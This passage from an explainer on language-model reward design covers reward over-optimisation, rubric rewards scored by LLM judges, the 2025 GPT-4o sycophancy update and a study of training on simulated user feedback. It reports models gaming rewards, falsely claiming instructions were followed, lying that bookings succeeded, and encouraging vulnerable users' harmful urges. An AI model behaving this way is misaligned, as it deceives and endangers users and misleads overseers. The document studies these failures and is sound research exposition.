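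They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other, best-of-$n$, needs no training of the policy: it writes $n$ replies and the proxy picks the highest-scoring one. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold scores followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

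The score starts at 0. The coefficient $\alpha$ controls the early rise and $\beta$ the later bend downward (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the KL penalty). With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the best-of-$n$ curve rises to 1.25 at $d = 2.5$ and falls back to 0 at $d = 5$. In general, the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and the reinforcement learning curve at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data with $n$ up to 1,000, then checked it with $n$ up to 60,000. It still fitted, which is better evidence for the formula than its fit to the data used to choose it.

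The downward bend means that the proxy is systematically wrong about the replies that optimisation finds. Random errors can't explain it. Suppose the proxy equals the true quality plus unrelated noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Choosing a reply that scores one point higher then gains half a point of quality on average. The proxy overstates the gain, but pushing it higher still helps. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to replies unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers are usually better in that data, a reward model can learn that longer is always better, and the policy will then write answers far longer than any in the data.

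Larger proxies and more comparisons both delayed or reduced the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly did better than chance. Adding or strengthening a KL penalty barely changed the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings, but it suggests that the penalty in the Reddit project limited the damage from a faulty score without making the score more accurate.

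They acknowledge that the experiment can't measure the gap between what labelers choose and what people actually want, and this limitation matters more for real use. The gold model was the truth by definition, so the experiment measures only how well a proxy copies its labels.

### What later studies find

These experiments used models related to GPT-3, and their exact numbers are now of historical interest. Later work still finds the same rise and fall, and Wang and colleagues report it across training methods and model sizes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model to exploit. The problem also occurs with scores that aren't learned from comparisons. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which trains on rubrics (written lists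 of criteria), the trusted score peaked at 31.2% about 240 steps into training, while the proxy kept rising to 72%.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with more recent models. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and the number of comparisons $M$ ranged from 600 to 300,000. They asked how far a developer should optimise with a given amount of preference data. Their theory puts the best achievable improvement roughly in proportion to

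$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once $K$ passes about $\log M$, further optimisation can't bring more real improvement and may reduce it. The logarithm of 600 is 6.4 and that of 300,000 is 12.6, so 500 times as many comparisons justify only about twice the divergence. In their experiments, the peak gold score followed the predicted dependence on $M$ closely. They tested it by selecting or reweighting ready-made replies, however, and have yet to train a policy or use human judgments.

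Another remedy is to keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes, so that the reward model is trained on the new kinds of text. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, did this for four rounds with small models and a gold model in place of labelers. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, especially when they trained each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far. Some remained after the fourth round, and most methods improved little after the third.

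An imperfect reward model doesn't always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy still ranks every reply correctly if its scores are all too high by the same amount. Errors matter if they favour the replies that optimisation will find, which is hard to tell in advance. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies.

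Ordinary accuracy tests may not reveal such errors either. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compares reward models' scores on its benchmark with the results of training policies on them. Among nine reward models that it lists as strong, the benchmark was almost no help in choosing one for PPO. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, but the policies trained on them with PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score.

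### What comparisons leave out

Even a model that predicted the labelers' choices perfectly would share the limits of those choices. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the Reddit method to many kinds of requests from OpenAI's customers, producing InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Labelers ranked four to nine replies at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Two labelers who supplied training data agreed on 72.6 ± 1.5% of comparisons, and two from a separate group who supplied none agreed on 77.3 ± 1.3%, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen at random.

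Some disagreement comes from haste or from pairs of summaries that are almost equally good, and collecting more labels helps with that. In the Reddit project, taking the majority choice of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. People also sometimes disagree because they want different things from a summary. One Reddit user was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. The first summary said she doubted whether to try on dresses at all, which she had not said. The second was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four labelers chose the first summary and three chose the second.

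If a reward model fits those seven votes exactly, the one-vote majority gives the inaccurate summary a score 0.29 points higher under the Bradley-Terry formula. Training then makes summaries like it more likely for all readers, including those who would have agreed with the three who voted against it. Stiennon and colleagues chose this pair to show the conflict between accuracy and coverage, so it isn't typical. But when the two conflict, a single score must still favor one over the other.

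A reward model can also exaggerate labelers' general leanings. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers edit summaries to improve them. When an edit made the summary shorter, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, found similar biases in newer systems. They rewrote answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, heavier in jargon or more like a list. The systems' choices differed from the majority view of three people in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, reward models' choices differed from people's more than half the time.

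Part of the explanation is in the training data. When only one of two answers contained a list, labelers had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and they had chosen answers with jargon 54.4% of the time in the equivalent comparison. A reward model can learn such a tendency as a shortcut and apply it where people wouldn't. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the padded or otherwise worsened answer was marked as worse, and conflicts fell to 32.5%. The percentages are approximate because the human comparison used only 100 questions for each kind of change, but the remaining gap is large.

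Agreement with the user is more complicated. In the same tests, people chose the flattering version about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it roughly 75–85% of the time. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human preferences. In HH-RLHF, an early collection from Anthropic, the preferred reply agreed more with the user than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where website visitors choose between two models' replies, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which drew on people in five countries.

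Much of this preference was reasonable, because the gap was often largest where the user was right. The worrying exception was Chatbot Arena, where the gap was 23.4 points when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships. In Community Alignment, the gap for such claims was slightly negative. The common explanation that people reward flattery and models learn to supply it therefore depends heavily on who compares the replies and what they are asked to judge. This is relevant to sycophancy in deployed models such as the 2025 version of GPT-4o.

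InstructGPT's labelers also had to guess what the customer wanted, because they had not written the requests themselves, and better instructions could not remove this difficulty. For a time, Ouyang and colleagues asked them to mark potentially harmful replies, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. Training treated each request as complete in itself, with one reply and one score.

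A labeler can judge a Reddit summary well because the post and the summary contain nearly everything needed. Responses to one of the sample requests from Ouyang and colleagues, which asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career, are harder to judge. A labeler can say which of two lists is clearer and more sensible, but only the person who asked can find out, perhaps months later, whether any of the ideas worked.

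## Health answers scored against written criteria

A labeler may prefer one piece of medical advice to another because it gives a safer dose or just because it is easier to read, and the choice alone doesn't show which. Developers can instead list what a good answer should contain and have a language model check each item. Teachers call such a list a rubric, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces its use in AI back to educational testing. As with the Reddit summaries, the score comes immediately.

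Developers became interested in rubrics as rewards because they wanted to extend the success of exact checking in mathematics and programming to open-ended tasks. Advice about chest pain, for example, has to be accurate, complete and safe, and no short program can check all that. A learned reward model can score such advice, but it tends to develop biases, such as favouring longer answers. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a compromise that splits the judgment of an answer into small questions that a language model can answer more reliably.

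### From criteria to a score

HealthBench, a test OpenAI released in 2025, has 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for them, roughly ten per conversation. The model under test writes the next reply in a conversation, and an LLM judge (a language model that scores text) decides whether the reply meets each of that conversation's criteria.

Gunjal and colleagues turned verdicts of this kind into a reward with a weighted average:

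$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the answer, and $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$. The value $c_j$ is 1 if the judge decides that the answer meets that criterion and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight keeps every reward between 0 and 1, however many criteria a question has. If the only criterion is that the answer matches a known solution, the formula becomes the exact check used in mathematics. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Criteria about pitfalls had a weight of 0.9 and were worded so that an answer met them by avoiding the mistake.

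In an invented example, a parent asks how many millilitres of paracetamol syrup to give a six-year-old with a fever. Suppose pharmacies sell the syrup in two strengths, and the right dose is 5 ml of the stronger or 10 ml of the weaker. The parent has the stronger one but doesn't say so. Answer A gives the dose for each strength and tells the parent to check the label. Answer B says to give 10 ml. Answer C says that no dose can be given without knowing the strength. All three explain how long to wait between doses and when to see a doctor.

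| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States how many millilitres to give (essential) | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Says how long to wait between doses (important) | 0.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Says when to see a doctor (optional) | 0.3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids giving a dose without considering the strength (pitfall) | 0.9 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 2.9/2.9 = 1.00 | 2.0/2.9 = 0.69 | 1.9/2.9 = 0.66 |

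Every verdict in the table is correct, but answer B scores higher than the honest answer C even though it would give the child twice the right dose. This happens because stating a dose is worth slightly more than avoiding the mistake. GRPO will favour answers like A if the policy sometimes writes them, but if it writes only answers like B and C, training will make the overdose more likely.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) gives HealthBench's own formula, which subtracts points for bad behaviour and divides by the total of the positive weights alone. With the same weights, B scores (2.0 − 0.9)/2.0 = 0.55 and C scores 1.0/2.0 = 0.50. These scores are a stretched and shifted copy of the others, so GRPO, which standardises scores within each group, would compute the same advantages from them.

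### What training on criteria achieved

Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o write criteria for about 20,000 medical questions, using a reference answer to each question. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood. A standard formula yields 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast can cause harm. An answer that applied the formula correctly and recommended all 780 would fail most of the seven criteria. By the weights above, it would still earn about a third of the full reward, because a weighted average gives credit for using the right formula and the patient's data even when the recommendation is harmful.

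The policy was a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. It wrote 16 answers to each question, GPT-4o mini judged them, and GRPO updated the policy. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy on Likert ratings, where the same judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 without criteria. The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than this baseline on HealthBench. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, policies trained with science rubrics gained up to 7%.

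For the 31% gain, the judge read all the criteria and gave the whole answer a single rating from 1 to 10, instead of using the weighted average. Gunjal and colleagues found the weighted average easier to interpret but more brittle, because someone has to choose the weights. HealthBench resembles training on rubrics more than training on ratings, and GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and testing, so some of the 31% may reflect the similarity between training and test. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond doesn't have this problem, because those questions have an answer key.

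A second experiment trained on HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others. It separated the effect of the criteria from that of having a reference answer.

| What the judge used during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| A 1–10 rating alone | 23.9% |
| A 1–10 rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Criteria that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
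| Criteria that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Criteria alone and a reference answer alone each added about 8 points, and the two together added 12. Much of the benefit therefore came from information in the rubric that helped the judge know the right answer.

In another comparison, removing parts of the rubric made little difference. The policy scored 37.2% with complete rubrics, 37.2% without the pitfall criteria and 38.8% without the importance labels. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a model writes weak pitfall criteria because it has to anticipate another model's mistakes. In the syrup example, only the pitfall criterion penalizes the overdose, so a weak one could do harm that would barely change an average score over 1,000 conversations.

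### Why fixed criteria wear out

A criterion no longer helps train the policy once every answer meets it. If all the answers in a group explain when to see a doctor, each receives the same 0.3 points. The group average also rises by 0.3, so the points cancel when GRPO subtracts the average from each score. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls such a criterion saturated.

Yes-or-no verdicts also produce ties between answers that differ in quality. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reduces these ties by scoring each criterion as the probability the judge assigns to "true" minus the probability it assigns to "false". If the judge assigns "true" 90% for one answer and 60% for another, and the remainder to "false", the answers score 0.8 and 0.2. Plain verdicts would have given both a 1.

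Reward hacking is harder to fix. *Rubric Dropout* found that the score on a rubric can keep rising long after a trusted score has peaked. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in short stories. Under a fixed rubric, the training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the share of stories that beat the starting model's did not improve consistently. Models trained on one criterion at a time, such as character development, kept improving on that criterion, but the overall quality of their stories peaked after about 100 training steps and then fell.

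Their remedy is to add a new criterion at about that point. A frozen copy of the starting model acts as the judge and compares the policy's answers in pairs, one criterion at a time. With $k$ criteria in use, the reward for answer $i$ is

$$R_i = \sum_{m=1}^{k} w_m W_{i,m}$$

where $W_{i,m}$ is the share of the other answers in the group that answer $i$ beats on criterion $m$. The newest criterion has half the total weight, and the older ones divide the other half equally. Suppose there are eight answers and three criteria. An answer that beats five of the other seven on the newest criterion, and two and four of them on the older criteria, earns ½ × 5/7 + ¼ × 2/7 + ¼ × 4/7, or 0.57. Comparing answers has the further advantage that the judge must still choose between them when all of them are good.

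Motwani and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters for HealthBench, using 13 general criteria and adding one every 50 steps. The table shows how much the model improved on the whole test and on a subset whose criteria several medical professionals had confirmed.

| Reward | Whole test | Confirmed subset |
|---|---|---|
| Rubrics as Rewards | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| HealthBench's own criteria for each conversation | 13.5% | 10.5% |
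| New criteria over time, each answer scored alone | 13.4% | 23.9% |
| New criteria over time, answers compared in pairs | 14.6% | 25.4% |

Most of the gain over Rubrics as Rewards came from adding the criteria gradually. Pairwise comparison contributed little here and more in fiction, probably because it is easier to tell whether an answer lists a drug's side effects than whether a plot is clear. Motwani and colleagues drew their 13 criteria from HealthBench's rubrics, so the training targeted what the test measures. Their 14.6% improvement is over the model before this training, so it isn't comparable to Gunjal and colleagues' 31% improvement over a rival training method.

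Tian and colleagues, by contrast, replace only criteria that no longer distinguish between the answers. In RARE, the policy writes eight answers and the judge scores them. If all eight get full marks on some criteria, another model compares the answers and replaces up to three of those criteria with new ones about the remaining differences. The judge then scores the same eight answers on the new criteria, and all other criteria and scores stay the same. In one group of film scripts, all eight contained the story elements the user asked for, so the new criterion was whether the story explained its own events. One script kept full marks, while another got zero because it described its ghost as a fear of failure and left the supernatural events unexplained.

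RARE raised the average quality score for video scripts to 75.8 out of 100, from 72.0 with a fixed rubric for each request. It worked best when the new criteria described a flaw to avoid instead of a quality to achieve. In 60 paired comparisons, a majority of human raters preferred RARE's script 38 times and the fixed rubric's 13 times. The gains on two other kinds of writing task were smaller. Tian and colleagues have not yet tried RARE on health answers, where removing a saturated criterion could be riskier. Once every answer includes a warning about overdose, the rule would allow the system to replace the criterion requiring it, and the reward would no longer discourage the policy from dropping the warning. In the script experiments, however, later scripts still mostly met the old requirements.

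Both methods restore differences between scores, but they don't guarantee that the better answer scores higher. That depends on whether the criteria are right and the judge applies them correctly.

### When the criteria are wrong

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a language model writes criteria for a question that the evidence can't answer. One task supplies extracts from a review of the drug ivermectin and demands a single percentage for the chance that it prevents COVID-19. The review had found no trials of prevention, so an honest answer has to explain that the extracts provide no basis for a figure. But Claude Sonnet's rubric gave full credit on one criterion for "0.0%", on the grounds that there were no trials. An answer asserting 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

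The questions in 169 tasks are unanswerable, and each task has a record of the claims that the evidence permits and rules out. Eleven models wrote rubrics for these tasks without being warned that the questions were unanswerable. Claude Opus 5 then read each rubric and wrote an answer designed to score as highly as possible, and a smaller Claude model scored that answer and an honest one against the rubric. The researchers counted a rubric as exploited if the designed answer made a claim that the evidence ruled out and still scored at least as high as the honest answer. On the 150 tasks that all eleven models attempted, 8% of the best model's rubrics and 26% of the worst model's were exploited.

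The failures were concentrated in a few kinds of task. Three Claude models' rubrics failed on 52–60% of the tasks where the evidence was insufficient, but never on those where the question rested on a false premise. Telling Claude Sonnet 5 to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered its rubrics' failure rate on 45 especially hard tasks from 67% to 49%.

The failure rates depend on which model judges whether an answer broke the rules. For one set of 45 rubrics and answers, changing only that model moved the rate from 33% to 76%. The conclusion that these failures happen regularly is therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

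Qin and colleagues didn't train a policy, and their main results depend on an author who sets out to exploit the rubric. In a small test without such an author, a model that never saw the rubric wrote five answers to each of 18 hard tasks, and the judge chose the highest-scoring one. In five tasks, there was no honest answer to select. In the other 13, the chosen answer was honest. This is reassuring about mild selection, but reinforcement learning involves much stronger optimisation than choosing among five answers, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments the damage grew with the amount of optimisation.

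### When the judge is wrong

Plesner and colleagues kept the criteria fixed and changed the judge. They compared the verdicts of 52 models on HealthBench answers with those of Claude Opus 4.6, and found agreement ranging from 51% to over 95%. Even the strongest judges, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were unanimous on only 81.5% of 454 criteria. Some mistakes are mechanical. For example, a model that only reads an answer can miscount its words. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) therefore let their judge run small programs to check such things.

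Plesner and colleagues then used 12 of the models as judges in training. The table shows some of the results on HealthBench for a policy with 8 billion parameters. The three strong judges scored the trained policies, and the agreement figures are averages over those three judges.

| Judge during training | Agreement with the strong judges | Policy's final score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT oss 20B | 84% | 0.37 |
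| Grok 4.20 | 78% | 0.46 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 78% | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 8B | 76% | 0.11 |
| LFM2 24B | 49% | 0.34 |
| No training | – | 0.33 |

Gemma 4 26B disagreed with the strong judges on more than a fifth of the verdicts, but the policy trained on its scores came within a point (0.01) of the best. Across health, law and finance, policies trained with Gemma scored on average one point below the best policy in each comparison. Grading 1,000 answers cost about $0.45 with Gemma and $133 with Claude Opus 4.6. Plesner and colleagues didn't repeat the training runs under controlled conditions, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance, but the failure with Qwen3 8B as judge is much too large to be.

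### Random and systematic errors

One study reports that rubrics often reward dishonest answers, and the other that training tolerates a judge who is often wrong. A natural explanation is that random errors average out and systematic errors don't. Suppose a judge gets every verdict wrong with the same probability $p$, whatever the answer says. If $r$ is the reward that correct verdicts would give, the expected reward is

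$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r] = p + (1-2p)\,r$$

With $p = 0.2$, the three syrup answers receive 0.80, 0.61 and 0.59 on average, compared with 1.00, 0.69 and 0.66 when the verdicts are correct. The order is unchanged, but the gaps shrink by 40%, so training needs more answers to learn the same thing. At $p = 0.5$ the gaps disappear. Plesner and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment with a consistent result, in which random errors in up to 20% of code-test results lowered performance by only about a point.

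The judges in the HealthBench experiment, however, made their own natural mistakes, which need not be random. If only the rate of error mattered, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 26B, with agreement of 76% and 78%, should have produced similar policies, but those policies scored 0.11 and 0.45. LFM2 24B agreed with the strong judges at about the rate expected by chance, and a smaller policy trained on its verdicts ended up writing replies about one token long. That judge may have favoured very short replies, but noise alone could also have made the policy drift, since nothing in the training held it close to its starting point. Plesner and colleagues don't identify which errors caused these failures, and they didn't test for reward hacking. They show that some inexpensive judges work well with good criteria, and that developers can't identify those judges from the agreement rate alone.

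Liu and Wang report a clearer case of a systematic error, which arose without a deliberate attacker. Their comparison included reward models that judge pairs of answers against criteria, and they trained a policy on the one of these that best predicted people's preferences. The policy learned to claim in its replies that it had followed the instructions, and it scored worse than the starting model on IFEval, which tests whether a model actually follows them.

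The distinction between random and systematic errors explains part of the disagreement. The rest arises because the two studies placed the error in different parts of the scoring process. Plesner and colleagues used HealthBench's criteria both to train the policies and to evaluate them, so a mistake in the criteria would have raised both the training reward and the evaluation score and gone unnoticed. Qin and colleagues studied such mistakes. In the syrup example, every verdict is correct and the answer with the overdose still scores higher than the honest one, so a more accurate judge would not help.

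A mistake in the criteria can also arise by chance. Qin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write six rubrics for each of the 45 hard tasks. In 27 of the tasks, only some of the six were exploited. If a developer writes one rubric per question and reuses it throughout training, as Gunjal and colleagues did, a chance mistake in that rubric becomes a systematic error for that question. Writing several rubrics and averaging their scores might remove some of these errors, though neither study tried it. Averaging wouldn't help where most of the rubrics share the same mistake.

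Criteria are more reliable when whoever writes them knows what a correct answer looks like. Gunjal and colleagues got better policies when a model wrote the criteria from a reference answer. When Qin and colleagues built rubrics directly from the record of permitted claims, none of the 45 rubrics was exploited, although they used the same record to decide what counted as an exploit. These results favour spending a limited budget on the criteria before the judge. In the syrup example, it is enough to change the essential criterion so that the answer must give a dose that matches the strength on the label, or ask for the strength if the parent hasn't given it. The honest answer then scores 1.00 and the overdose 0.34.

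## The GPT-4o update that rewarded users' approval

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. Such ratings appeal to developers because users provide them for free and know what they wanted when they asked. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users who could supply them, whereas physicians have to write criteria like HealthBench's by hand.

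*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy narrowly, as a tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt signals it. The problem in ChatGPT was broader. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

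OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, including rewards for correctness, safety and users' approval, and the weight given to each shapes the model's behaviour. The April update combined the new thumbs reward with changes to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, more recent data and other adjustments. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined with the others. OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift.

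The update generally did well on prepared sets of prompts. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI hadn't asked them to look for sycophancy and had no test for it among its release checks. It released the update based on the prompt and A/B test results.

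*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees and describes a sharper version of this disagreement. Users in the A/B test preferred the new version's replies and were more likely to return each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that the model was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language.

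The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Kelsey Piper, a journalist quoted in Fortune, guessed that flattering answers win side-by-side comparisons but annoy people who get such answers all the time. That would explain why the tests and the public reaction differed. Alternatively, most users may have continued to like the update, since the complaints came from the most vocal ones.

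The thumbs reward does not explain all of GPT-4o's sycophancy, because the version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the time. Schechner and colleagues at the Wall Street Journal, whose report Low (2025) reprints in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, trace the sycophancy to earlier training. They report that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o heavily on users' choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. A person who worked on the model described training a language model to copy users' preferences and then maximising its score. The Reddit project used the same method, but its preferences came from hired labelers who had instructions to judge accuracy. Neither of OpenAI's accounts reports a training run without the thumbs reward, which would have separated its effect from that of the other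 changes.

### How a second reward changes the ranking

OpenAI didn't give the weights in its accounts, but an invented example shows how a modest change in them can reverse what training favours. A user asks for an opinion on a business plan, and the policy writes a frank reply and a flattering one. On the primary reward, the frank reply scores 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. On approval, they score 0.4 and 0.9. If approval has weight $w$ and the primary reward has the rest, the total is

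$$R = (1-w)\,R_{\text{primary}} + w\,R_{\text{approval}}$$

| Weight on approval | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The frank reply scores 0.2 higher on the primary reward and 0.5 lower on approval. If approval has weight $w$, the two replies tie when $0.2(1-w) = 0.5w$, which gives $w = 0.2/0.7$, or about 29%. Above that weight, the flattering reply scores higher overall.

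Suppose approval starts with 10% of the weight, and two separately developed changes each add ten percentage points. With either change alone, approval has 20% of the weight and the frank reply still scores higher, but with both it has 30% and the flattering reply scores higher. Each change would pass if tested alone, and the fault would appear only in the combined update, much as OpenAI suspected had happened.

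The flattering reply leads by only 0.01 at 30%, but in some training methods the size of a lead doesn't matter. If GRPO compared only these two replies, dividing by the standard deviation would give the winner an advantage of +1 and the loser −1, whatever the gap. Training would therefore push towards flattery at 30% as strongly as it had pushed towards frankness at 20%.

The tipping point also depends on how far apart the primary reward scores the replies. If the gap were only 0.05, a 9% weight on approval would be enough to determine which reply scored higher overall. A mathematics answer is plainly right or wrong, so a little weight on approval does no harm. With personal advice, a general-purpose reward may barely separate a kind, honest reply from a kind, misleading one, and the users' ratings then determine which one the policy learns to write.

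### Approval now, consequences later

A thumbs-up comes within seconds and refers to one reply, so the developer doesn't have to work out which part of a conversation it applies to. But it records only how the reply seemed at that moment. Someone who quits a job on ChatGPT's encouragement may press the button that evening and run out of savings in the spring, with nothing to link that outcome to the reply. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of the two accounts, attributes the update's sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT evolves over time.

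Users may not notice sycophancy in the replies they approve. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 people worked on problem-solving tasks with a highly sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one. Only seven noticed a difference and described it in terms related to sycophancy. One participant thought the sycophantic chatbot had offered no alternative ideas because the questions hadn't been open-ended enough. Participants still felt they had improved more at the task with the less sycophantic chatbot. Users' feedback depends on what they are asked, and asking whether they got better at a task is closer to the real aim than asking whether they liked a reply.

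*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model to study how harm can build up over a conversation. A simulated user updates a belief perfectly rationally after each reply, while the chatbot picks replies that support what the user already thinks. The user can become convinced of something false, even if they suspect the chatbot is sycophantic and keep estimating how sycophantic it is. Extreme sycophancy was less dangerous to these wary users because they soon detected it and became sceptical. The result is about idealised reasoners, but it is a reason to worry about mild flattery that no single rating would reveal.

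Dependence is harder still to see in the figures. The return visits that counted in the April update's favour don't distinguish people who have come to rely on a chatbot from people who find it useful, since both return every day. The makers of some companion apps have gone further and selected models that produce longer conversations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. How far ChatGPT caused these crises is disputed, and some of the people might have become ill anyway.

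### Training on simulated users

OpenAI changed several things at once, so its update doesn't isolate the effect of user ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already run a controlled experiment, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, and optimised it for ratings from simulated users. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which suits such feedback because it learns from single replies marked good or bad and doesn't need pairs of replies to compare. In each round, the current model talked to simulated users, another language model supplied the ratings, and KTO made the best-rated behaviour more likely and the worst-rated less likely.

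| Environment | What the simulated user does | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Describes a strong urge towards something harmful, such as drug use or theft | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking assistance | Asks for a booking, which fails because of an error the user can't see | Say that the booking succeeded, or steer the user away from booking |
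| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the dangers, so that more users try it |
| Political questions | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. Williams and colleagues saw the same pattern in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

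In the first version of therapy talk, every user gave good ratings when the model encouraged their harmful urges, which is unrealistic. In the next version, most users rewarded sound advice and only a minority rewarded encouragement. Each user came with a short background, which for the minority hinted that the person was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when the minority made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges and to treat everyone else properly. The hints didn't have to mention gullibility, as long as the groups differed in some other recognisable way.

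If the model had to treat all users alike, the preferences of the other 98% would prevail, but it can adapt its reply to the user. Suppose that careful advice gets a reward of 0.8 from most users and 0.3 from the vulnerable ones, while encouragement gets 0.1 and 0.9. Giving everyone careful advice averages 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.3, or 0.790, and giving everyone encouragement averages 0.116. Giving careful advice to most users and encouragement to the vulnerable ones averages 0.802, the highest of the three. The extra 0.012 is enough to reward the behaviour in training, but a developer watching the average would hardly notice it.

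The researchers tried two remedies. The first, mixing examples from standard safety datasets into the training, didn't reduce the harmful behaviour much, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the models' scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which made the models look safer than they were. These tests were a poor guide even without the safety examples, because training on user ratings often left the scores unchanged. In therapy conversations where 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original.

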